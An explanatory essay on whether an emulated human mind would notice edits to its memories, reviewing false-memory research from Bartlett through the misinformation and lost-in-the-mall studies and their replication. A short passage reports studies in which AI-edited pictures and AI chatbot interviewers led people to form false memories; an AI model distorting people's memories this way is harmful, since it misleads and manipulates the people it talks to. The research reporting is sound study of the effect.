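# What human false-memory research shows about whether an edited mind would notice

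## Why would human memory errors tell us anything about emulated minds?

A false memory is an experience of remembering something that did not happen, or that happened differently. Using little more than misleading questions, altered records and repeated interviews, psychologists have led healthy volunteers to misremember details of what they saw, recall childhood events that never took place and defend answers they never gave. Most of the volunteers suspected nothing at the time.

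Some writers on digital minds see a warning in this. If engineers could one day run a working copy of a person's brain on a computer, whoever controlled the computer could change what the copy remembered. If people are this poor at spotting errors in their own memories, the copy might never find out.

### What an emulation would be

A whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a hypothetical computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and remember as that person does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original system, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

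Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up a memory. A true emulation would draw on the memory trace, the lasting physical change that stores a memory, or would report that it has none.

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The largest piece that anyone has mapped down to the connections between neurons is about one cubic millimetre. In March 2026, Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the company Eon Systems had uploaded an insect, but *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the simulated body came with its own controllers for walking and grooming, which the brain model only switched on. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) notes that the model also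 ran on a static map of connections. The virtual fly therefore cannot form a memory that anyone could edit.

### Who could change what it remembers

A memory edit is a deliberate change to what a mind has stored about its past. Changing a living person's memories usually means telling them a story and hoping they come to remember it as true. An emulation's memories would sit in computer storage, so an operator could instead make a direct write, a memory edit that changes the physical or digital store itself. For example, an employer might delete an emulated worker's memory of refusing a job, or add a memory of agreeing to it.

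Edits that precise would require someone to know how the brain encodes a particular event, but a cruder edit, such as restoring a mind from a backup, would not. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Anders Sandberg, an early writer on the ethics of emulation, on an emulation that dies and is restored from a backup without its memories since that backup. Anyone who could restore a week-old backup could remove a week of a mind's past in the same way.

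The fullest statement of the worry comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*. Sandberg writes that the software, data and mental states of an emulation can be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system" that runs it. Two sentences later, Sandberg mentions "undetectable violations", with illicit copying as the example. Copying gives the original nothing to notice because it leaves the original unchanged, while an edit changes the mind that would have to notice it. Sandberg's "such as" leaves room for edits among the undetectable violations, but Sandberg doesn't argue in this passage that they belong there. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, reporting on a talk, also lists editing among Sandberg's concerns, beside copying and instant erasure.

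Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, builds a moral argument on Sandberg's passage. Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one party is vulnerable to another when it lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. Emulations would fit this definition about as fully as small children do, but they would have adult minds and could remain vulnerable for their whole existence. Chomanski also quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who compare the manager of a simulated world to a god who can adjust an inhabitant's psychological parameters or change the past by returning to a save point.

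Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man named Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a person. That person's body would contain a hidden device that only Balthasar could use to alter their personality, intelligence and moods, or to kill them. Chomanski argues that Balthasar may morally accept in a world of perfectly just people but not in a world of sadists. For the real world, Chomanski's answer depends on what stops people from abusing such power.

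Sandberg suggested protecting emulations through strict privacy, legal ownership of the hardware they run on, and perhaps encryption or tamper-resistant machines. How well these protections would work depends partly on ordinary computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that openly shared emulation technology would be safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, and might be more dangerous if they cannot. Chomanski objects that those who enforce the rules would be no more trustworthy than those who run the machines, and so prefers a market of competing protection agencies. Emulations would pay an agency for security and switch to another if conditions became disagreeable.

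Detection matters in practice under that proposal because a customer who cannot tell that someone has changed its memories has no reason to switch agencies. Chomanski expects rival agencies to monitor how emulations fare, since each badly protected one is a potential client, and this outside monitoring would not depend on what the emulation notices. But the easiest way to discover tampering is through a complaint from the victim, and if the argument from human memory is right, victims would seldom complain.

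### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human remembering is reconstruction. A person who recalls an event builds an account of it from stored fragments, general knowledge and present cues, and does not replay a recording.
2. When errors enter this reconstruction, people rarely notice them.
3. An emulation of a human brain would inherit the same memory system, since it reproduces the causes of the original's behaviour.
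4. Therefore an emulation would rarely notice if someone edited its memories.

The premise that an emulation would inherit human memory errors depends on the definition of emulation. If a model remembers as its original did, and for the same reasons, it should also misremember as its original did. A copy with flawless recall would be a different kind of mind from the person it came from. This is in slight tension with the diary example, in which the emulation simply accesses the trace of a childhood memory. If human remembering is reconstruction, a faithful emulation would also have to rebuild the childhood scene, and would sometimes get it wrong.

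The argument also assumes that edits are enough like ordinary memory errors that a mind that fails to notice the errors would also fail to notice the edits. Whether they are depends on how well findings about suggestion apply to changes written directly into memory.

### Remembering as reconstruction

The idea that people rebuild the past when they remember it comes mainly from the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett and his 1932 book *Remembering*. Bartlett asked people to read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", in which two young men go to a river to hunt seals, fog comes in, and they hear war-cries. The readers then wrote the story out from memory. In one version, called repeated reproduction, the same person wrote it out again after longer and longer delays. In another, called serial reproduction, each person's account became the text that the next person read, as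 in the game of telephone.

The retellings drifted in a consistent direction. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* (2026) reports that readers reordered events, supplied causal links they felt were missing and dropped what made no sense to them. Study Mind's revision notes, *Bartlett (Memory)*, give the usual small examples of a canoe becoming a boat and seal hunting becoming fishing. Bartlett argued that people remember using schemas, organised expectations built from earlier experience, and that material which does not fit a schema changes until it does.

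For most of a century, no one successfully replicated the repeated-reproduction result. Several researchers tried partial versions, failed, and concluded that the effect might not be repeatable. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, then followed the original procedure closely. Their subjects read the same story and recalled it after 15 minutes and again after a week, and the experimenters tested as many as they could find six months later. The subjects forgot a good deal, but the share of distorted material in what they did recall also grew with the delay. At long delays, they added statements that were not in the story.

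Bartlett concluded from the original experiments that remembering is "hardly ever really exact". Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that the data never supported such a broad claim and that textbooks have broadened it further. Bartlett chose a story from an unfamiliar culture because it was likely to change in the retelling. Bartlett's book also includes cases of striking accuracy, such as a woman who could still recall two proper names from the story about ten years after her first test. Schemas preserve memories as well as distort them, since material that fits what a person already knows should persist more or less unchanged. Late in life, Bartlett denied having said that literal recall was impossible; he said he had claimed only that it needed special conditions. Wagoner, in *The Constructive Mind*, similarly complains that "reconstructive" has come to mean "distorted",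 whereas Bartlett used it for the way people form and use the past to meet present needs.

So the premise about reconstruction is best read as a modest claim about how remembering works, one that allows for a great deal of accuracy. Read that way, it has wide support today. *Defending the narrative self* (Schechtman, 2026) reviews the evidence that remembering and imagining share mechanisms. Patients who have trouble recalling episodes from their past also have trouble imagining future ones, and brain scans show a large overlap between the two activities. In Schechtman's everyday examples of the resulting mistakes, someone vividly remembers stopping at a diner with great pie on a road trip, but gets the colour of the rental car or the song on the jukebox wrong.

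Bartlett found the errors by comparing retellings with the printed story, but the person who wrote "boat" had no printed story to compare with. Counting such errors doesn't show whether the writer had any doubts, so the premise that people don't notice them needs separate experiments.

### Remembering an event and believing it happened

Those experiments depend on the distinction between recollection and belief. Recollection is re-experiencing an event, usually with images of it, while belief is trusting that the event occurred. The two mostly go together, but *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* gives the example of birth, which everyone believes happened to them but no one recollects. The same is often true of a first birthday party.

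People can also keep a memory after they stop believing it, which psychologists call a non-believed memory. *Unringing the bell* recounts that the psychologist Jean Piaget had a childhood memory of the family's nanny fighting off a kidnapper. As an adult he learned that she had made the story up, but he still had a vivid picture of the attack. In a model by Scoboria, Mazzoni, Kirsch and Relyea, described in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, people believe whatever they remember and find plausible whatever they believe. The model fitted most of the ratings the researchers collected for ten possible childhood events, but it doesn't fit cases like Piaget's.

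Recollecting an event and believing it happened seem to depend on different things. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust towards commission* (2025) reports that sensory detail and emotional intensity predict how strongly people recollect an event but not how firmly they believe it happened, while plausibility judgements predict belief but not recollection. Belief also weakens more easily than recollection when other people contradict it.

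Researchers who ignore the difference between believing and remembering can badly overcount false memories. In one study of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, two-thirds of participants appeared to claim memories of film footage that does not exist. The review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* reports that when the experimenters questioned them more closely, about 80% of those claims turned out to be beliefs without any recollection. These people believed they had seen the footage but did not picture themselves seeing it. That is a false belief, and the term "false memory" is better kept for cases where the person has the experience of remembering.

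An editor of emulated minds would likewise have to choose between implanting a belief and implanting a memory. An emulated worker could be sure of having agreed to the job without remembering it, as people are sure of having been born, or could recall the room, the handshake and the other person's voice. Results about one kind of edit may not hold for the other.

### What counts as noticing

The argument's conclusion is that an emulation would rarely "notice" an edit, and "notice" can refer to several abilities that experiments measure in different ways.

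Unprompted noticing means suspecting, with no hint from anyone, that something has altered a memory. For example, a woman telling friends how she fell off a pony when she was six might stop because it occurs to her, without anyone questioning the story, that she may know the scene only from her brother's account. Unprompted noticing is hard to measure because asking people whether anything seems wrong gives them a hint. Also, someone who doubted every memory would catch every alteration, so the number of correct suspicions means little without knowing how often people doubt unaltered memories.

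Prompted identification means picking out the altered memory after learning that there is one. Suppose a friend who came on the road trip hears the diner story and says that one detail is wrong. The person telling it then has to work out whether it was the car, the song or the pie. A guess would be right a third of the time, so a score on this measure has to beat the rate expected from guessing.

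Recovery can mean getting back the original memory or ceasing to believe the false one. A man clearly remembers posting a birthday card, then finds it in his coat pocket a month later. He stops believing that he posted it, but he may still picture the letterbox, as Piaget still pictured the kidnapper, and he may not remember putting the card in his pocket. Finding the card is enough to correct his belief, but he can recover the original memory only if some trace of it survived.

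## Do people notice when later information changes the details of a memory?

Hundreds of experiments have tested how easily the small details of a memory change, such as which sign stood at a road junction or which tool a workman picked up. Nearly all have the same three phases. People watch an event, usually as slides or a film. Then they read or hear something about it that includes a false detail, which the experimenter does not point out. Finally, they take a test on the original event. Psychologists call the drop in accuracy caused by the false detail the misinformation effect.

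### The stop sign experiments

The best-known version comes from Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*. They tested a total of 1,242 subjects in five experiments and a pilot study. The main set of 30 colour slides shows a red Datsun driving along a side street to a junction, turning right and knocking down a pedestrian. Half the subjects saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield (give-way) sign.

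In the first experiment, 195 students watched the slides and then answered 20 questions about the accident. Question 17 asked some students whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the stop sign. For the others, the question said "yield sign" instead. Because the question is about the passing car and takes the sign for granted, a reader has little reason to check the sign. The students next spent 20 minutes on an unrelated short story, then looked at pairs of slides and picked the one in each pair that they had seen before. Of the students whose Question 17 had mentioned the correct sign, 75% chose the right slide, compared with 41% of those whose question had mentioned the wrong one. Guessing would have produced a score of 50%.

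The gap between 75% and 41% overstates the harm, because a question that mentions the correct sign reminds people of what they saw. The fifth experiment made a fairer comparison, with people who read nothing about the detail. It used new slides in which a car backs into a man in a car park. Four details varied between subjects, so that some saw a pair of skis leaning against a tree, for instance, and others saw a shovel. All 80 subjects then read a description supposedly written by someone who had had much longer to look at the slides. They picked the right slide 70.8% of the time when the description left the detail out and 55.3% of the time when it gave the wrong one, a drop of about 15 percentage points.

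Misleading information reduced accuracy more when people read it after a delay. In the third experiment, which had 648 subjects, people who read nothing about the sign were up to 87% correct straight after the slides, but were guessing within two days. Among people tested between 20 minutes and a week later, those who read about the wrong sign immediately after the slides were right 46% of the time, compared with 31.5% for those who read about it just before the test. Loftus and colleagues suggested that memories become easier to alter as they weaken.

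FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the sign experiment. In that 2025 study, by Wiechert and colleagues, misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls.

### How large the effect is

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* gives the broadest estimate. This meta-analysis of three-phase experiments published between 1975 and 2022 combines 1,764 results from 432 studies with 51,845 participants. The average effect was g = 0.659 (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 1.122).

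The statistic g is the control group's average score minus the misled group's, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.659 means that the average misled person scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation below the average control, not that misinformation fooled 66% of people. If scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of the controls would do better than the average misled person.

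The results behind that average vary widely. In the meta-analysis, almost 92% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments instead of chance (a measure called I²). The reported variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.85, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects followed a bell curve, misinformation would make no difference or improve memory in roughly one in five results. The meta-analysis proposes treating the misinformation effect as a family of related phenomena, some of which come from memory itself and others from the strategies people use on different kinds of test.

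The effect tends to be larger where the control group remembers more, which makes sense because people who have no memory of a detail have little accuracy to lose.

The average also doesn't reliably show how often people make these errors in ordinary life, because experimenters choose details that produce them. Putnam, Sungkhasettee and Roediger (2017), in *When Misinformation Improves Memory*, point out that much of the literature relies on a few sets of materials. They quote one team that made a new film for such experiments and kept revising it to get the largest possible effect from each false detail, removing items that had no effect. The studies therefore show that people can easily acquire such errors, but a random detail from someone's life might be harder to change than one selected this way.

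### Mistaking something read for something seen

A common explanation of the error is a failure of source monitoring, which means working out where a memory came from. Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024), in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, give the example of a witness who sees a thief carrying a spanner and later reads an account that mentions a screwdriver instead. If the witness remembers the screwdriver but attributes that memory to the theft rather than the account, they falsely remember seeing it. This mistake is easy to make because someone who reads about a screwdriver may picture one, and can later mistake that image for something they saw.

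Another theory, fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people store both the exact form of a detail and its gist. Here, the exact form is the spanner, and the gist is that the thief had some sort of tool. If a witness can recall only the gist, a screwdriver is consistent with what they remember.

Asking people where they remember each detail from reduces the errors but does not eliminate them. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, showed 180 students slides of a man stealing a woman's wallet, then gave them a written account of the theft. For half of the students, the account contained false details. On a two-choice test, the misled students got 44% of the critical items wrong, compared with 29% for the controls. A second test asked whether they had seen each item in the slides, read it in the account, encountered it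 in the first test, or never encountered it. Misled students said they had seen 30% of the false details in the slides, compared with 23% for the controls, so the gap between the groups fell by about half.

The false account also mentioned a display of shoes in a shop window and green vegetables in the victim's shopping bag, which had no counterpart in the slides. Among the misled students, 24% said they had seen the shoes and 32% said they had seen the vegetables, compared with 8% of the controls for each item. The misled students were explicitly given "I read it" as an option, but many didn't choose it.

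*The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes two recent experiments in which AI supplied the false detail. In one, by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab, people looked at pictures and later saw versions that AI had edited or turned into video. For example, a woman who was not smiling in the original smiled in the edited version, and many people later remembered the smile as part of the original. In the other, by Chan and colleagues (2024), AI chatbots interviewed some witnesses to an event, while others had a more conventional interview. The witnesses interviewed by chatbots formed more false memories, and these persisted over time.

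An edited picture may also remove a clue that written misinformation leaves behind. Loftus and colleagues suggested that fewer people were misled about the shovel than about the road sign because readers imagine one particular shovel, and then the shovel in the test slide looks wrong. An AI-edited photograph shows exactly what the false detail looks like, in the same form as the original. That ought to make the two harder to tell apart, although, according to the review, deepfake videos do not seem to create more false memories than a convincing story or photograph.

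### When people catch the change

The second of the 1978 experiments was an early test of whether people who chose the wrong sign really believed they had seen it. They might instead have remembered the real sign but chosen the other one to please the experimenter, or because they trusted the questionnaire over their own memory. Ninety people took the slide test and then read an explanation of the study, which said that one question might have assumed a stop sign, a yield sign or neither. They then marked which sign they had seen and which sign, if any, the questionnaire had mentioned.

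Thirty of these people had received the wrong sign, and 17 of them had then chosen the wrong slide. Two of those 17 (12%) now answered both questions correctly, as did four of the 13 (31%) who had chosen the right slide. Together, that is six of the 30, or 20%. Random guessing would get both answers right about 17% of the time, because one question had two possible answers and the other had three.

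This is prompted identification, and on these numbers people could barely do it. But the test was hard, because no one learned from the explanation that their own questionnaire had been wrong, and those who had just chosen the wrong slide had to contradict themselves a few minutes later.

Misled people also showed little sign of noticing their errors. On their first test, Tousignant and colleagues asked students to rate each answer from 1 (certain) to 3 (a guess). Controls gave their wrong answers an average rating of 1.95, so they had some sense that they might be wrong. Misled students gave their wrong answers an average of 1.52, close to the 1.44 they gave their right ones. They were also no slower to answer than controls, though weighing one memory against another might have slowed them down. In the 1978 experiments, people who encountered the wrong sign shortly before the test were more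 confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

People seem most likely to catch a false detail when they first encounter it. Tousignant and colleagues proposed that a memory is more likely to change if the person does not immediately notice a conflict between the new information and what they remember. Psychologists now call this the discrepancy detection principle. The first hint of it was that slower readers made fewer mistakes on the test of sources. Students who made five errors had spent an average of 7.6 seconds on each critical sentence, while those who made one had spent 10.1 seconds. The other test showed no reliable link with reading speed, so this evidence was suggestive at best.

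The next experiment tested directly whether people notice a false detail. The account of the theft now contained only one, giving the victim's friend short curly black hair when her hair in the slides was red. The 120 students believed they were judging a graduate student's writing style, and nobody warned them about errors. As soon as they finished, the experimenter asked whether they had noticed any discrepancies between the account and the slides. Twelve percent of the 60 slower readers mentioned the hair, as did one of the 60 faster readers.

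That comes to eight people out of 120, or about 7%, and it is the closest these studies come to measuring unprompted noticing. The experimenter's question was itself a hint, but it came after the reading and still drew very few reports. Forgetting the hair colour cannot fully explain why so few people reported the error. In the first experiment, 74% of students who read an account with no mention of hair colour later chose red over black. If everyone who had forgotten was guessing, about half of the students must have remembered. Most people who could have caught the error apparently didn't notice it as they read.

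Reading speed also affected whether people noticed the discrepancy. When the experimenters told 90 new students to read either quickly or slowly, 11% of the slow readers reported it and none of the fast readers did. In a final experiment with 180 students, slow readers chose the correct hair colour 63% of the time and fast readers 48%. But paying more attention doesn't always protect memory, because someone who skims too fast to register the false detail cannot absorb it. Tousignant and colleagues therefore expected people to be most vulnerable when they pay enough attention to take the detail in but too little to question it.

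The phrasing of a false detail affects how much attention it gets. In earlier work by Loftus, people more often accepted a non-existent moustache when a question about whether the intruder had spoken mentioned it in passing than when the question was about the moustache's colour. An obvious error can also make people warier of subtler ones. Putnam and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment, also by Loftus, in which one of several false details was so blatant that she expected everyone to notice it. Of the 23 people who read it, 21 rejected it on the final test, and they also rejected subtler false details.

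### Remembering that something changed

Noticing a change is more useful if the person later remembers having noticed it. Putnam and colleagues showed 72 students six slide shows of 50 photographs each, followed by written accounts with one sentence per photograph. In one slide show, a man breaking into a car finds some $1 bills. The matching sentence could describe them as $1 bills, "U.S. currency" or $20 bills. On the test, the students chose between $1, $5 and $20. After each answer, they also said whether they remembered the detail from the pictures, the text or both. If they said both, they were asked whether the two had agreed.

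Half of the students knew before reading that the accounts might contain inconsistencies, and pressed a key whenever they spotted one. They flagged 44% of the false details, 17% of the details that the account had repeated correctly, and 12% of the neutral ones. They clearly did better than chance, but they missed more than half of the changes even though they knew to look for them.

Students who missed the change later remembered the original detail worse than neutral details. Those who noticed it remembered the original about as well as neutral details, so the misinformation effect disappeared. When students in either group recalled at the test that the text had contradicted the pictures, they remembered the original better than neutral details, so the misinformation had improved their memory. This is probably because noticing a conflict brings the original picture back to mind, which strengthens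 the memory of it, and links that memory to the fact that the text was different.

Some of this advantage may come from which details people notice. People can only spot a conflict with something they remember, so the details they flag will tend to be ones they already knew well, while the neutral comparison details include many that nobody remembered. Putnam and colleagues conclude that misinformation mostly affects details that are not very memorable.

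Telling half of the students to watch for inconsistencies made no difference to how well they did overall, though the researchers had expected it to help. They suggest that the other students probably began to notice inconsistencies without being told, because each student met 24 false details, several times more than in most such experiments. If that is right, someone who makes many changes to a person's memories is more likely to be discovered than someone who makes one.

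Brassil and colleagues reviewed nine studies of adults and found that people with higher general intelligence, better perception or better memory tended to be less susceptible to misleading information, though no ability made anyone immune. Even people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their own lives in great detail, accepted false details in a 2013 experiment by Patihis and colleagues. Brassil and colleagues caution that this rare ability seems limited to events in people's own lives and may not help them much as witnesses to events in someone else's.

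In every one of these experiments, people had a chance to catch the false detail because it reached them as a message. When they read a sentence about black hair, they could briefly compare it with their memory of red hair. A direct write to an emulation's memory could be made without giving the emulation a chance to compare the new detail with the old one.

### Is the original memory overwritten?

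Whether a misled person can recover the right detail depends on what happened to the original memory. The new detail may have altered the stored memory, or both details may be in memory, with the newer one preventing recall of the older. Loftus and colleagues considered both possibilities but admitted that their experiments could not determine which was correct, because a memory that seems to be gone might still come back with the right cue.

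It's also possible that many people never stored the sign. To test this, the researchers asked 90 subjects to fill in a diagram of the accident scene immediately after the slides. Overall, 45% put in the correct sign. When the diagram included a sketch of the car approaching the junction, which drew attention to that spot, the figures were 60% for the stop sign and 52% for the yield sign. So at least half of the subjects had stored the sign, but a large minority may have had no memory of it to overwrite.

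In 1985, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that this minority could account for the whole effect. In one version of their slides, a maintenance man uses a hammer to repair a chair in an office. The misled group then reads a text that calls the tool a screwdriver, while the control group's text just calls it a tool. On the standard test, both groups choose between the hammer and the screwdriver.

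Suppose that 40 out of every 100 people remember the hammer and the other 60 have forgotten it. In the control group, the 60 guess and half of them are right, so the group scores 70%. In the misled group, 40 people also remember the hammer, but suppose that half of the 60 who forgot it recall the screwdriver from the text and choose that. The other 30 guess and 15 of them are right, so the group scores 55%. This is a large misinformation effect, even though the text did not erase anyone's memory of the hammer.

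To solve this problem, McCloskey and Zaragoza removed the screwdriver from the test, so that people choose between the hammer and something new, such as a wrench. The 30 people who believed the tool was a screwdriver can't choose it, so they have to guess like everyone else who forgot the hammer. The misled group and the control group then both score 70%.

If misinformation does destroy memories, the modified test should detect it. Suppose misinformation erases the memory of the hammer for 10 of the 40 people who would have remembered it. Then 30 people remember and 70 guess, so the score is 65%. The table shows all three cases. The last one assumes that half of the 70 people who don't remember the hammer adopt the screwdriver.

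| Group (per 100 people) | Remember the hammer | Adopt the screwdriver | Have no answer in mind | Score, hammer or screwdriver | Score, hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70% | 70% |
| Misled, no memories lost | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55% | 70% |
| Misled, 10 memories lost | 30 | 35 | 35 | 47.5% | 65% |

Small memory losses are easy to miss on the modified test because half of the people who lose the memory still guess correctly. If 10 people lose it, the score falls by only 5 points.

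McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with the modified test and found no significant difference between controls and misled subjects in any of them. Controls averaged 74.5% and misled subjects 71.5%. They concluded that there was no evidence that misinformation impairs the original memory.

Later studies gave conflicting results, so Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994) pooled them in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*. They found 48 comparisons that used the modified test and set aside four in which both groups scored too high to reveal a difference. Only 14 of the remaining 44 had shown a significant effect. Across all 44, however, controls averaged 75.8% and misled subjects 71.7%, a difference too consistent to be chance. The misled group did worse in 30 of the 40 comparisons that were not ties.

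We can use the assumptions of the worked example to estimate roughly how many memories were lost. If everyone who did not remember was guessing, a score of 75.8% means that about 52 people in 100 remembered the original, and a score of 71.7% means that about 43 did. By that estimate, about one in six of the people who would otherwise have remembered the original did not remember it after receiving misinformation. The figure for adults could be lower. Two studies of children supplied five of the 44 comparisons and the largest drops, between 12 and 18 points. Without them, the average drop falls from about 4 points to less than 3. Other studies of children found smaller effects or none, so age alone does not explain the large drops.

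The modified test also seems to miss some damage. A person can pass it without remembering the hammer if they are sure there was no wrench. In a timed version, misled subjects were as accurate as controls but took longer to answer, whether they were right or wrong, so something was still interfering with their memory.

Even a real drop on the modified test does not prove that the original memory is gone. Payne and colleagues count a memory as impaired whether it has been replaced or has only become harder to reach, and either could lower the test score. The results do rule out the strong version of overwriting, in which everyone who reports a screwdriver has lost their memory of the hammer. Many of them never formed a memory of the hammer, so they have none to recover.

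Other people still have the original memory and might recover it under better conditions. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, found that a warning just before the test reduces the misinformation effect by more than half on average. A late warning cannot restore a memory that no longer exists, although on a two-option test some people could reach the right answer by rejecting the answer they had read.

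The original memory often survives in these experiments partly because the experimenters had no way to remove it. Editing the memory directly could delete the hammer, and no cue or warning would then bring it back unless another trace of it survived.

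## Can people be made to remember whole events that never happened, and do they suspect it?

The people in the slide experiments had seen an accident or a theft and misremembered one detail. In implantation studies, researchers use suggestion to make people remember a whole event that never happened. Psychologists began running these studies in the 1990s, during a bitter dispute over whether therapists who searched for forgotten childhood abuse were instead planting false memories of it. Planting a memory of abuse would have been unethical, so Loftus chose a milder event, getting lost in a shopping mall as a small child.

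### Lost in the mall

*The Formation of False Memories* (Loftus and Pickrell, 1995) describes one of the first subjects, a 14-year-old called Chris. He received short descriptions of four childhood events, three of them true and one that his older brother had helped make up. In the made-up event, Chris got lost at a mall in Spokane, Washington, when he was five, and was crying hard when an elderly man rescued him.

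Chris wrote about all four events every day for five days, and remembered more and more about getting lost, including his fear that he would never see his family again. A few weeks later he could describe the rescuer's blue flannel shirt, balding head and glasses. He rated the clarity of this memory at 8 out of 11, compared with 1, 5 and 10 for the true events. When the experimenters told him that one of the four was false and asked him to guess which, he picked a true one, and then had trouble believing that the false one was getting lost.

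The main study had 24 subjects, aged 18 to 53. An older relative of each supplied three true stories from when the subject was between four and six, avoiding family legends and anything traumatic. The relative also said where the family used to shop and who went along, and confirmed that the subject had not been lost in a mall around that age. The experimenters used these details to write a false story in which the subject got lost for some time, cried, and got back to the family with an elderly woman's help. One subject's story took place at a K-Mart, where she had supposedly run ahead to be first in line for a blueberry ICEE.

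Subjects received all four stories in a booklet, with the false one always third, and wrote down what they remembered of each. They were to say so if they remembered nothing. Two interviews followed at intervals of one to two weeks. The interviewers were friendly but pressed for details, and encouraged subjects to try to remember more before the next session.

When they filled in the booklet, seven of the 24 subjects claimed some memory of getting lost. One changed her mind at the first interview, leaving six (25%), and the number was still six at the second. The subjects remembered something about 68% of the true events. Loftus and Pickrell offered the result as an "existence proof" that such a memory can form, and made no claim about how many people in general would form one.

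They attribute this to a gradual failure of source monitoring, the ability to keep track of where a memory came from. At first, the person knows that the story of getting lost came from the booklet. Over the following weeks, the person gradually forgets this, and the story mixes with memories of real shopping trips and with other stories about lost children. When an interviewer asks again, the person recalls images of a mall and of a lost child, and mistakes them for a memory.

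### The replication

Lawyers and expert witnesses cited the study in abuse cases for decades, although its main result came from six people. In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated it in Ireland with 123 participants. They registered their methods and analyses in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data. They also turned away 63 other people whose relatives thought they might really have got lost in a shopping centre.

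The procedure was almost the same, except that an online survey replaced the booklet and the interviews took place by video call. Two researchers independently classified each account as a full memory, a partial memory or no memory, and a third settled disagreements. A full memory meant that the participant substantially remembered the event. A partial memory required some actual remembering, however little, and speculation alone did not count.

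By this scheme, 18 participants had a full or partial memory of getting lost when they filled in the survey, 24 had one at the first interview, and 43 (35%) had one at the second. Of those 43, ten had a full memory and 33 had a partial one. Three participants reported the memory throughout the study and still claimed it after learning that the story was made up, so they may really have got lost without the relative knowing. Leaving them out lowers the rate to 33%.

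When the interviewer asked participants themselves at the end of the second interview whether they remembered each event, only 17 (14%) said they remembered getting lost. Another 64 (52%) did not remember it but believed it had happened. The remaining 42, about a third, neither remembered nor believed it.

The 52% is hard to interpret as a change of mind. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* points out that implantation studies do not systematically measure what people believe beforehand, so some participants may already have assumed that they got lost in a shop at some point. It is also reasonable to believe your mother about something she says happened when you were five. Participants who did so acquired a false belief, but their memories need not have failed.

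The false memories were also weaker than the true ones. The 43 participants whom the researchers judged to have a false memory rated the clarity of their memory of getting lost at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for the true events. They rated their willingness to testify in court that the event had happened at 3.5 out of 10 for getting lost and 6.7 for the true events. Even those who said outright that they remembered getting lost were less willing to testify to it than to the true events.

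Outside observers were not very good at detecting this weakness. Murphy and colleagues showed extracts from 111 of the interviews to 1,006 members of the public, who acted as mock jurors and were not warned that any of the memories might be false. In 39% of cases, the jurors thought the speaker remembered the event, and in another 41% they thought the speaker believed it had happened but didn't remember it. They judged that the event had really happened in 70% of cases where the speaker had claimed to remember getting lost, and still did so in 58% of cases where the speaker had neither remembered nor believed it.

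Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, object that the study was nothing like a trial, where jurors hear lawyers cross-examine witnesses and argue that the witnesses are mistaken. This is a fair criticism of the study as evidence about courts, but it also means that an observer who only listens to someone describe the past, with no reason for suspicion, will usually accept a false event.

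### No one suspected, but most could pick out the fake story

Murphy and colleagues report that none of the 123 participants voiced any unprompted suspicion that the researchers were trying to plant a memory. Before the interviewer explained the study, none claimed to have known its real purpose either. Since none of the 81 people who remembered or believed the false event voiced suspicion, the true rate of spoken suspicion under these conditions is probably below 4%.

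One participant described running down the stairs of a shopping centre into a clothes shop and meeting an old woman in a navy skirt. The participant told the interviewer, "It's weird because, last week I didn't remember any of this", and a little later remarked that the skirt was a strange thing to remember. Both observations were good reasons to doubt the memory, and the participant made them without any help, but then said how safe the old woman had seemed.

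Other people in these experiments reject the false event but still don't suspect a trick. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) note in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* that some participants say at once that the event never happened to them, often adding that it must have happened to their brother. They correctly reject the story as part of their own past, but they attribute it to a relative's innocent mix-up. Doubting a memory is therefore much more common than concluding that someone has tampered with it, and the zero refers only to people who concluded there was tampering.

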